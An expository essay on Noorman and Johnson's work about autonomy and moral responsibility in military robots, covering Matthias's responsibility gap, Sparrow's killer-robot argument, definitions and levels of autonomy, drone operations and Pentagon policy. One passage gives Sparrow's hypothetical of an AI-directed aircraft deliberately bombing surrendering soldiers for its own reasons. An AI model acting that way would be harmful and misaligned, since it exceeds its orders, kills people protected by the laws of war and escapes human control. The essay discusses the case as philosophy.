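# Noorman and Johnson on Autonomy and Responsibility in Military Robots

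## What is the responsibility gap that Noorman and Johnson were answering?

*Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014), by Merel Noorman and Deborah G. Johnson, is about who is responsible for what military robots do. A military robot here is a machine, such as a drone or an unmanned ground vehicle, that carries out some tasks for armed forces without moment-to-moment human control. Noorman and Johnson's central claim is that people who debate such robots use "autonomy" as a metaphor and treat what it refers to as a black box, without examining its inner workings. They argue that the questions about responsibility change considerably once one looks at how designers and developers understand and build autonomy.

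Noorman and Johnson were answering a worry that other philosophers had raised over the previous ten years. If a machine decides for itself what to do and does something terrible, it may be unfair to hold any human responsible. This is called a responsibility gap.

Noorman and Johnson's work on military robots was part of a larger project on artificial agents, meaning software and machines that perform tasks for people without direct human control. The US National Science Foundation funded the project under the title "Ethics for Developing Technologies". Johnson was then a professor of applied ethics in the University of Virginia's School of Engineering, and Noorman was a postdoctoral fellow at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences in Amsterdam, according to a set of recommendations from the same project (Johnson and Noorman 2014). Their paper appeared in *Ethics and Information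 Technology* a year after Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) introduced a special issue of the journal on armed military robots.

### When it is fair to hold someone responsible

Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, which Noorman sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. They must have known, or been able to work out, what might follow. They must also have acted freely, since people generally excuse someone who had no other choice.

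Computers complicate responsibility. A pilot can fly a drone from a ground station half a world away and experience little of what the flight does to the people below. Information systems can also mislead the people who use them. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not object because they thought the *Vincennes*, with its sophisticated Aegis tracking system, had information they lacked.

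Of the three conditions, control matters most for the responsibility gap. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, discusses it as the "control requirement", a label she takes from critics who reject it. Under this requirement, it is unfair to hold people responsible for outcomes or behaviour they could not control.

Philosophers also speak of the problem of many hands, which arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part. Without the other failures, any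 one person's negligence might not have killed anyone.

In the Therac-25 case, many people could have acted differently, so there is responsibility to assign, but it is hard to trace and divide among them. A responsibility gap would be a different and worse problem, because investigators could trace every contribution perfectly and still find nobody who had the control that blame requires.

### Matthias: machines that change their own rules

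The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, who worked as a computer programmer before moving into robot ethics. The Irish Times (2023) quotes the philosopher John Danaher describing Matthias's 2004 paper as "an obscure article in an obscure journal". The paper appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which published Noorman and Johnson's paper ten years later.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias begins with the custom for ordinary machines. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. Matthias reads this custom as a rule about control. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle is normally solely to blame, but if the candle explodes,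 the manufacturer is at fault.

Sometimes nobody is at fault for an accident. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose that the vehicle learns. It stores a video image of each stretch of terrain it crosses, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route over similar terrain. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was appropriate and free of mistakes, and that the fatal decision rested partly on experience the vehicle gathered after landing, which was not in the original program.

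Matthias gives similar examples involving everyday machines. In one, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's algorithm will eventually minimise overall waiting times, but still be unable to predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon. In another, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power, and injures a child while running around the flat.

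One of Matthias's examples, a system for diagnosing lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, fits less well. Its designers deliberately made it favour false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. Matthias excuses the programmer on the ground that this was the best anyone could do and that the limitations were clear beforehand. That may be a good excuse, but it rests on disclosure and sensible trade-offs and has little to do with the maker losing control of the machine.

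The general argument rests on a survey of programming techniques, each of which leaves the programmer with less control. In conventional code, the programmer writes every statement, anyone competent can inspect it, and any error is the programmer's. Expert systems draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, so the programmer no longer controls the order of execution, but people can still read and correct the facts and rules. An artificial neural network stores its knowledge in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so the designer has to infer what the network has learned by testing it. Reinforcement learning goes further because the system learns by trial and error while it is at work, and the designer has to permit errors as part of how it functions. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution writes the program. Finally, autonomous agents act where their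 makers cannot watch them, and Matthias's examples include the targeting systems of military missiles.

Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could sufficiently control.
2. Some machines change the rules by which they act while they are operating.
3. The makers and operators of such a machine can no longer fully predict or control what it does.
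4. So it is unfair to hold them responsible for those actions, and because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions", nobody is responsible.

Matthias doesn't think human supervision can solve the problem. Some of these machines run too fast for a person to follow, some have more information than their operators, and some exist because no expert is around. He also thinks it is unrealistic to do without them. He concludes that moral practice and legislation must find a way to deal with the gap.

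### Sparrow: the weapon that bombs surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) asks the question about war. At the time, the US Army's Future Combat Systems project aimed to have a "robot army" ready by 2012. Sparrow is concerned only with future weapons that would act on reasons of their own, drawing on something like beliefs, desires and values, and would revise these as they learned. He takes no position on whether such weapons are possible, but asks what would follow if they were. He thinks "fire and forget" weapons, which find their own way to a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

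Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the machine understood the situation and the likely consequences. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps it wanted revenge for robot comrades. A human who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

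Sparrow treats it as a condition of *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct during a war, that someone can justly be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths. He argues that killing people when no one can answer for the decision disrespects them by treating them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. He adds that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. Sparrow says that accidents in which no one is to blame do not refute the principle, because they are regrettable failures to live up to it. He objects to weapons whose nature makes such failures typical, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

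Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible, starting with the programmers. They are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and Sparrow thinks this possibility is part of what it means for a system to be autonomous. He compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

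The commanding officer seems a more promising candidate for responsibility, and is the one the armed forces prefer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts that the same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons if their autonomy only makes them unpredictable. But he doubts that this is all it does, because militaries want "smart" weapons for being *more* reliable than shells. Unlike shells, the weapons he imagines choose their own targets, so an officer's orders influence what they do without determining it. The less the orders determine, the greater the risk of punishing officers for decisions they did not control, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold them responsible at all.

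The remaining candidate is the machine itself. On Sparrow's account, to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a proper object of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up, damaging it or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and to a sense of having wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. The exclusion of the machine depends heavily on Sparrow's assumption that punishment requires suffering. A robot that met this standard would be a moral person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of sparing soldiers, since its death would matter as much as theirs. Sparrow believes that machines will never meet this standard.

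Sparrow uses a comparison with child soldiers to explain how a machine could be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear any itself. Children make real decisions, and the adults who order them into battle do not fully control them, but children do not understand the moral weight of what they do and are not proper objects of punishment. The comparison does not depend on children being unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to occupy the same middle ground for the foreseeable future. The comparison makes that middle ground easier to believe in, but it also leaves room to blame the adults for arming the children in the first place, whether or not they are responsible for each killing.

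Sparrow concedes that requiring a human operator to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He does not expect the requirement to last, because combat is speeding up beyond human reaction times, enemies can attack the communication links, and a force that drops the requirement gains an advantage over those that keep it. This is a forecast, and the rest of his argument applies only to the extent that armed forces let machines decide, or let human decisions depend on what the machines report.

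Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unethical because an army that deploys them must wrong someone. It can either hold no one responsible, which wrongs the people the weapons kill, or hold the commanding officer responsible for actions outside the officer's control, which wrongs the officer.

### The step that both arguments take

Matthias thinks that society will go on using learning machines and has to adjust its moral and legal practice, while Sparrow thinks that armies should not use autonomous weapons. But both infer directly from the machine's autonomy that no person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. Sparrow makes this step more explicit, writing that the connection between programmers and results "is broken by the autonomy of the system".

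Noorman and Johnson question this premise. In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, they complain that writers generally frame the gap as an inevitable outcome of complex technology, citing Matthias as an example. They say that if a gap ever appears, it will be because humans decided to deploy machines without knowing how the machines would behave. Matthias and Sparrow do both mention such decisions. Matthias remarks in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, then sets this aside as a different point. Sparrow considers the officer who knowingly accepts the risk, and argues that the weapon's autonomy eventually cancels the officer's responsibility.

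Much therefore depends on what the autonomy consists in. Matthias explains how each kind of program escapes its programmer's control. But Sparrow says that an autonomous weapon *could* attack the wrong target, in some sense that goes beyond a shell landing in the wrong place, and that the nature of this "could" must remain "somewhat mysterious". He leaves it unexplained at the point in his argument where the commander stops being responsible, and this is a fair example of the black box that Noorman and Johnson set out to open.

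## What does "autonomy" mean in a military robot, and who decides how much it has?

Noorman and Johnson's argument about the black box has four steps, which go roughly like this:

1. People who debate military robots use "autonomy" as a metaphor. They take a word for something that people have and apply it to machines.
2. Because the word is familiar, it seems to need no explanation. People argue about what follows from a robot's autonomy without asking what it consists of, and so treat it as a black box.
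3. The people who design and develop robots have to be more specific. Their work shows what they understand by autonomy and how they "make" it.
4. The questions about responsibility then change. Instead of asking whether anyone can be responsible for an autonomous machine, one can ask who gave it which tasks, within what limits, and who was supposed to be watching.

They make an exception for Matthias, who does distinguish several kinds of programming.

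Johnson and Noorman acknowledge in their recommendations in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine that computer scientists use "autonomy" as a metaphor to explain how a new technology would work and to give themselves a goal. The metaphor becomes a problem when people who know the word from moral philosophy or everyday life assume that it means the same thing in computer science.

### What engineers mean by it

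Some computer scientists use "autonomy" to mean advanced automation. In *Principles for the Future Development of Artificial Agents*, Johnson and Noorman describe this as machines operating for long periods without direct human intervention. An autopilot is a simple example, and its autonomy is limited to the process it automates.

Others mean that a machine can find its way around using an internal model of its surroundings. The Tomahawk cruise missile does something like this, as the computer scientist Thomas Hellström explains in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* (2012). The missile measures the height of the terrain below by radar and compares it with a stored map. Near the target, it compares its camera images with stored pictures.

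Still others mean only that a machine responds to its environment, with its program determining how it responds to input from its sensors. Very simple devices can meet this standard. Hellström discusses a widely cited definition of an autonomous agent as one that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. A thermostat meets this definition, and Hellström thinks a landmine would have to count as fully autonomous.

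Johnson and Noorman do not always divide these overlapping meanings in the same way. *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare* (Johnson and Noorman 2014), published in the US Army's journal *Military Review*, distinguishes high-end automation from two other conceptions, according to a blog post about the article, *human factors ethics and morality* (2014). In one, robots are more "flexible and unpredictable" than automated systems in deciding how to pursue goals that people have set. In the other, collaborative autonomy, the robot turns to its operator for major decisions. The flexible and unpredictable robot is closest to the machines that worry Matthias and Sparrow, but people still set its goals.

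The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, defined autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. Noorman and Johnson quote this definition in a note to their paper. It applies to particular actions rather than the whole machine, so a drone could be autonomous only in landing. The board added that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that the software contains the limits its designers set.

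A morally autonomous person acts freely on their own reasons, and philosophers usually tie this kind of autonomy to free will, intention and responsibility. The engineering definitions, by contrast, are about what a machine can do without help, so a machine could meet all of them without having any reasons of its own, as the thermostat does.

Sparrow stipulated that his imaginary aircraft acts on something like beliefs, desires and values, which is much closer to moral autonomy, so he did not simply confuse the two. Noorman and Johnson's point counts more against anyone who reads that an actual drone is "autonomous" and concludes that it must be developing into Sparrow's aircraft.

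### Levels of automation

Engineers have also tried to measure how much a machine does for itself. One of the works that Noorman and Johnson cite is a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, in which Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale with ten levels. Six of them show the range:

| Level | What the human and the computer do |
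|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job, up to the point of giving it to the computer to carry out. |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow. |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it. |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. |
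| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and whether to tell the human. |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters a great deal for a weapon, because if the operator is distracted or unsure, a level 6 weapon fires and a level 5 weapon does not. Military writers describe level 5 as having a human "in the loop" and level 6 as having a human "on the loop". Hellström, citing a 2009 US Air Force document, writes that the military's long-term goal was to have humans on the loop.

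The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy. After reviewing many studies funded by the Department of Defense, it concluded that the levels focused too much on the computer and too little on how the computer and its operator work together. The board also said that a system can be at several levels at once, because a person may have to approve some functions while the computer handles others. A drone might fly itself at level 7 while its weapons stay at level 5. The levels wrongly implied that a machine stays at one level for a whole mission. The board proposed that designers decide explicitly which functions belong to the human and which to the computer, and allow for the division to change during a mission.

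This is very close to what Noorman and Johnson want people to look at when they open the black box, though the board wanted better machines and was not trying to settle who is to blame for their mistakes. A scale like Sheridan and Verplank's is still useful for describing a single function, but it becomes misleading when someone gives one number to a whole robot.

### A drone that flies itself

Johnson and Noorman's example in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine is an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), an aircraft with no pilot on board. People may call it autonomous because it can take off, land and fly between waypoints, the points that mark out its route, without human intervention under "normal conditions". Its autonomy then consists of a division of work:

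- The aircraft takes off, flies from one waypoint to the next, and lands.
- The operator may still have to monitor how the aircraft performs when conditions are irregular.
- To be ready for that, the operator has to be aware of the aircraft's status continuously and be able to understand it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as normal. If the UAV crashes in a crosswind, it matters whether the designers tested it in crosswinds, whether they told the buyer about its limits, and whether a commander sent it up anyway. Saying only that the UAV was autonomous leaves these questions out.

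The UAV in this example is autonomous but still under human control. Its ability to steer itself does not make the operator less responsible, because the operator's job is now to monitor it. Nor does that ability make the UAV responsible, since following a route unaided takes neither free will nor intentions. Being able to navigate also does not mean being able to choose whom to attack. Johnson and Noorman mention UAVs that could by then take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by themselves, and point out that this is quite different from making targeting decisions in combat.

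Monitoring an aircraft may well be harder than flying it. Someone who suddenly has to take over needs to understand the situation as well as a pilot who has been flying all along, and has probably had less practice. The Defense Science Board found that poor design often made it harder for operators to work with their machines. If a control station's displays make the aircraft's status hard to understand, the operator may have a good excuse for a mistake, and the people who designed or bought the displays owe an explanation.

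The waypoint example is easy because the UAV doesn't learn or decide to fire at anyone. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, is a harder case. Hellström describes how, in automatic mode, it finds, evaluates, tracks and shoots at approaching objects without an operator. A computerised radar system decides whether to fire by estimating the objects' speed and direction. But people restrict the gun to a "kill box", an area where civilians aren't allowed. One can still ask who switched on the automatic mode, who drew the box and who was supposed to keep civilians out of it.

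So even when a machine makes the decision to fire, there can still be plenty of human decisions to examine. Hellström doubts that kill boxes will be much help with advanced robots that move around freely, because they will meet new situations. As that happens, the list of human decisions becomes less informative, and it would be less informative still if the robot also learned. Examining these decisions shows that calling a robot "autonomous" doesn't by itself rule out human responsibility, but it leaves open whether some kinds of autonomy could.

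### Could the robot be responsible?

Hellström thinks people will increasingly hold robots themselves responsible. Because ordinary definitions of autonomy count landmines as autonomous, he introduces "autonomous power", meaning how much a machine can act, interact and decide on its own. A landmine has very little, since it can only explode when triggered. He proposes that the more autonomous power a robot has, the more we tend to assign moral responsibility to it.

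There is some evidence for this. Hellström cites a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more for its errors when it decided for itself whether to continue at one stage than when it asked a human for confirmation. They also seemed to blame the robot less when it explained its behaviour. These studies concern errors in hospitals, offices and deliveries, so they are only weak evidence about how people would react to a killing in war.

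Hellström thinks learning matters most. If a robot changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame, it may make sense to "punish" it. This avoids Sparrow's objection that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer, since Hellström's kind of punishment only has to change what the robot does next.

Johnson replies that Hellström treats responding to praise and blame as comparable to reinforcement learning. She says his argument ultimately rests on people's tendency to assign responsibility to robots, not on anything that would justify it. Noorman and Johnson similarly note in their 2014 paper that he does not exactly argue that robots will be responsible. Johnson and Noorman say that people who confuse machine autonomy with moral autonomy may infer, without justification, that machines can be responsible or that humans are less responsible for what machines do.

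I would expect Hellström to accept most of this.

He himself writes that being inclined to assign responsibility does not justify doing so, and he wants designers to use research on this tendency so they can control it where it is unwanted.

Johnson's reply also faces a difficulty, because she holds that responsibility depends on shared norms and expectations. She allows that people might one day expect robots to explain their own behaviour. If that expectation became general, she could not easily dismiss it as a mere tendency. She would have to argue that blaming robots is a bad arrangement, and she does argue that holding humans responsible keeps pressure on developers to make their machines safe and reliable.

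### Who decides how autonomous a robot is?

Johnson thinks that Matthias and Sparrow treat technological development as a sequence in which each breakthrough leads to the next, ending in machines that nobody understands. She draws instead on science and technology studies, a field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Researchers in that field say that development could have gone differently and looks like a straight line only in hindsight.

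Technical feasibility matters, but it depends on researchers continuing to work on a problem and funders continuing to pay them. Engineers decide which tasks to give to the machine, regulators decide whether anyone may use it, and the media and the public affect what regulators and buyers will accept. Johnson describes this as a negotiation, in which people with different interests push for the design that suits them until they settle on one. Her example is Google's self-driving car, whose design would depend partly on what it took to convince regulators and the public that it was safe. Noorman applies the idea to the military in *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), where the negotiations are about what the technologies should do and mean.

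The Defense Science Board found that, in practice, designers often decide implicitly what to leave to the computer, without examining the consequences for users. Under the pressures of war, the military rushed unmanned systems into use and bypassed the formal test process. Troops often first learned to use the systems in combat, and used them in ways the engineers had not anticipated.

This supports Johnson's claim that people, and not the technology alone, determine how autonomous a robot is. But it also shows that a robot's autonomy can result from many human decisions without anyone deciding how much the robot should have, so saying that people "chose" it can make the process sound more deliberate than it was.

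A contingent development can still be hard to change. Sparrow's forecast that armies will stop requiring human approval is based on how people respond to competition, not on technology having a logic of its own. Johnson's criticism therefore fits Sparrow less well than she suggests.

### Did the military turn toward supporting human decisions?

Johnson cited the Defense Science Board's 2012 report to show that development could go in more than one direction. She took it to suggest that military technology would focus less on robot autonomy and more on robots that support human decision-making.

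The Defense Science Board wrote that the true value of unmanned systems was to extend and complement what humans can do, not to replace them directly. But it also concluded that the military was using autonomy too little, after the Pentagon had asked it to find opportunities to use autonomy "more aggressively". It wanted to see more use of proven capabilities such as automatic take-off and landing and waypoint navigation. It complained that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders imagine computers taking uncontrolled action, which was holding back adoption. The board saw better collaboration between humans and machines as a way to get more autonomy into use, whereas Johnson presented collaboration and greater autonomy as alternatives.

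The language of collaboration lasted for some years. In the preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report by the think tank CNAS on an air-defence missile system, Paul Scharre quotes Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work on "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". But automation and autonomy were also core parts of the same strategy.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to set it up late in 2027 to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will also set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational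 change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months after Hegseth's announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The 2012 report was therefore a poor choice as evidence of where the Pentagon was heading. Johnson's broader claim that development is contingent still holds, since creating a command is a human decision. But it would also have held if the opposite decision had been made, so it is hard to test against events.

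The command's name doesn't show how much its machines will decide. The word "autonomous" would cover both a drone that flies between waypoints while a person controls its weapons and one that selects and attacks targets by itself.

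## How is responsibility for a military robot negotiated and distributed?

Noorman and Johnson argue that people decide who is responsible for a military robot in much the same way as they decide what it does by itself. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies*, Noorman argues that continuing negotiations among those involved determine whether, and how far, people are responsible for a robot's behaviour. These negotiations also cover what responsibility means and who should have it.

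### Responsibility practices

In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, Johnson and Noorman define responsibility practices as the established ways in which people in a community understand, evaluate and distribute responsibility. People become responsible for something because others expect certain behaviour from them and everyone roughly knows what will follow if they fall short.

A new engineer learns what the job involves from training manuals, codes of ethics and regulations, as well as from colleagues and the organisation's unwritten rules. Others assume that an engineer who accepts the job also accepts its duties. An engineer who neglects them may be spoken to privately by a colleague or get a bad annual evaluation. After a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the public may demand an explanation from the whole profession. A soldier's responsibility to follow orders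 comes from a similar mix of sources. Military culture and daily routine reinforce it, military codes state it formally, and military courts have refined the codes.

Some practices remain in dispute. If a search engine returns pornography, some people blame the person who typed the query, while others blame the search engine's designers or the owners of the websites.

Johnson and Noorman prefer to think of responsibility in terms of practices because the usual moral notions concentrate on one individual's actions and capacities. Someone who works with complex technology may control and foresee only part of what their actions lead to. Practices also apply before anything goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robotics company that people expect to build in safeguards. The prospect of paying damages may lead the company to make safer robots, but the company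 may also look for ways to shift the blame.

### Who owes whom an explanation?

Johnson thinks that the kind of responsibility at issue with robots is accountability, and adopts a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which works like this:

1. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct to the forum.
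2. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
3. The actor may face consequences.

The forum can be a person, a group or the public. Johnson adds that the actor and the forum generally share expectations, so the actor accepts that an explanation is due.

People can be accountable in this sense for a death without being at fault for it. They owe an explanation, which may clear them. In Matthias's story of the Mars vehicle, the programmer who says that the algorithm was appropriate and free of mistakes is already giving an account. A forum could then ask how the programmer tested the algorithm, and whether anyone should have let the vehicle learn on that terrain.

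Accountability also suits cases with many hands, because several people can owe explanations at once. After an accident, Johnson would ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, whether the instructions explained how to use the technology and whether the users followed them. Each group answers for its own contribution. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, contrasts accountability with liability, which is a search for someone to blame and to pay compensation. Once a court has found that person, everyone else may no longer have to answer for their part.

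### Two decisions that are easy to confuse

Johnson points out that a future with robots for which no human is responsible would require people to make two decisions:

- They would have to create, release and accept machines that nobody can understand or control.
- They would have to accept an arrangement in which no human is responsible for what those machines do.

People can decide to use a machine they cannot fully control without also deciding that nobody is responsible for what it does. In some areas of law, people can already be strictly liable for harm they could not control. An army could likewise buy a learning weapon, admit that it cannot fully predict what the weapon will do, and name in advance the officer who will answer for it. That might be unfair to the officer, which was Sparrow's complaint, but it would be a different problem from having nobody answerable.

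Johnson leaves open whether people will accept that no human is responsible, hold manufacturers accountable, or divide accountability among several parties. Reason's *Deborah Johnson on Human Responsibility Keeping Robots in Check* summarizes her views more confidently, saying that experience suggests liability, insurance and public criticism will make humans take responsibility. Those pressures probably work better on a carmaker than on an army at war.

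People can also drift into the second decision. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: the problem of many hands, the belief that bugs are inherent in large software systems, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' practice of claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. An organisation with all four could end up with nobody accountable for its machines, without anyone having proposed that.

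### Drones in the US armed forces

Engineers had been developing UAVs for over fifty years when Johnson and Noorman wrote their recommendations, but the debate about responsibility had only recently intensified, largely because of military drone operations. Noorman uses the arrival of UAVs to illustrate how responsibility practices change, focusing on negotiations within the US armed forces.

The recommendations describe in general terms how pilots had to learn new skills, commanders had to develop new strategies, and the armed forces adopted new procedures and made decisions differently. As a result, people had to work out new ways of assigning responsibility, both inside and outside the military. Johnson and Noorman took the growing argument in the media about drone warfare as a sign that the United States was still developing the norms, policies and laws to govern it.

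News reports outside Noorman's study describe a dispute over who should be allowed to fly drones. StrategyPage's *The Sergeants Shall Not Pass* (2010) reports that General Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, publicly rejected calls from Air Force commanders to let non-commissioned officers operate drones. All of the Air Force's operators were officers, while most of the Army's were enlisted troops. The Air Force was struggling to train 400 operators a year, while the Army had recently grown from 1,400 operators to 2,300. The Army's growth is somewhat less impressive than it looks, since most of its operators flew the Raven, a five-pound aircraft that takes only 80 hours to learn.

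The Air Force leadership relented in late 2015 and agreed to let non-commissioned officers become operators, according to StrategyPage's *The Return Of the Flying Sergeants* (2015), which expected thousands to do so over the next few years. Two services in the same country had given similar work to people of different rank, and one later changed its policy. The aircraft did not require either arrangement. The reports cover skill, status and staffing, though, and contain little about who would be accountable for a bad strike.

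Responsibility for firing is a more direct example. Geographical Imaginations' *The Grim Reaper*, a discussion of Reaper drone crews, describes how the ground force commander and the pilot in command share responsibility for releasing a weapon. Even when a controller calls for a strike that meets every legal requirement, the crew may feel that something is wrong. One crew member recalled an armed man leaving a compound in a Taliban area as friendly forces approached, which met the criteria on what he called a "tick-box" view. Crews regard deciding when not to fire as part of their job. A formal rule determines when they may fire, but they also rely on an informal sense of what a good crew would do.

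This sort of judgement can fail. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) examines an air strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. Military personnel identified "military aged males" in a group of vehicles, dismissed the possibility that women and children were present, and described the vehicles' movements as "tactical manoeuvring" or "flanking", which helped them establish hostile intent. Holder argues that they were so good at establishing the targets' legality that they failed to look at the scene in any other way, and civilians died unnecessarily. They were following a responsibility practice, so showing that people have negotiated one is not enough to show that it protects anyone.

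Some of the negotiation also happens out of public view. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* argues that the ways people use AI in weapon systems, away from public debate, can themselves establish what counts as normal and acceptable. If so, soldiers and engineers may already have settled a question that the public expected to discuss.

### How design affects who can answer

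Johnson and Noorman write in *Military Review* that responsibility practices depend on how tasks are distributed. Moving a task from a person to a computer therefore changes who has to explain what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this happened in public administration, where computers took over many decisions about student loans, benefits and speeding tickets. Officials who dealt with the public lost much of their discretion, and responsibility moved to the managers and computer experts who turned policy into algorithms. Targeting software could likewise move discretion from a drone's crew to the people who write the software's rules.

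The design of an operator's screen also affects who is responsible for a mistake. An operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine testified that she had got used to its many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she didn't notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. If a drone's control station produced that many pointless warnings, an operator who missed a real one would owe an explanation, and so would the people who designed and bought the station.

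Designers can also build in a system that records what a vehicle does. Johnson and Noorman suggest that investigators could use the record to reconstruct an accident and decide who is accountable for it. In Bovens's terms, the forum could ask questions based on the record. The record would be less useful for finding out whether an operator understood what was on the screen.

Responsibility practices are easier to arrange early in a robot's development. Google's self-driving cars set off a debate about liability in California and Nevada once they were on the streets, but by then the developers had made many decisions about how the cars should behave. A machine built without a recorder, or without a way for the operator to intervene, limits the responsibility practices that people can adopt later.

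### The principle and the four recommendations

Johnson and Noorman presented a draft of their advice to experts in robotics, law, philosophy and policy at a workshop in January 2013, and revised it in response. The advice starts from the principle that responsibility for the behaviour of artificial agents "resides with human beings". They quote the computer scientists Mamdani and Pitt, who say that owners need not approve an agent's every action, but assume responsibility for everything it might do on their behalf. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, opens with an older version of this idea, when Admiral Hyman Rickover testified on radiation safety in 1961 that people who delegate a responsibility still have it.

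The four recommendations are:

1. Understand artificial agents as sociotechnical systems, in which machines and social practices work together.
2. Address responsibility in the early stages of development.
3. Be careful and explicit about what "autonomy" means in each case.
4. Think about responsibility in terms of responsibility practices.

Johnson and Noorman give the example of a robot that finds its own way around a hospital to deliver telemedicine care. Its engineers have to test it, the hospital has to train the staff who operate and maintain it, and the buyer has to check that it will not conflict with the hospital's procedures. Someone who thought of the robot only as a machine could easily overlook the buyer's responsibility.

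Noorman and Johnson's overarching principle is best read as a proposal that people not give up human responsibility. Johnson allows that people could adopt an arrangement in which no human is responsible, so she cannot also hold that human responsibility is guaranteed.

### National and international rules

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is a formal policy of this kind. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and the word "appropriate" leaves much to negotiate for each weapon.

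The directive also distributes duties among bodies that include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the combatant commands and the Defense Department's inspector general (Mitchell Institute, 2024). The Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, argues that the rules on autonomous weapons that the UN General Assembly has called for therefore already exist, and that this should ease some of the concern about these weapons. But all of these bodies are inside the Defense Department. The directive can set out what officials owe to one another, but it does not give the relatives of someone killed by a US weapon a forum of their own.

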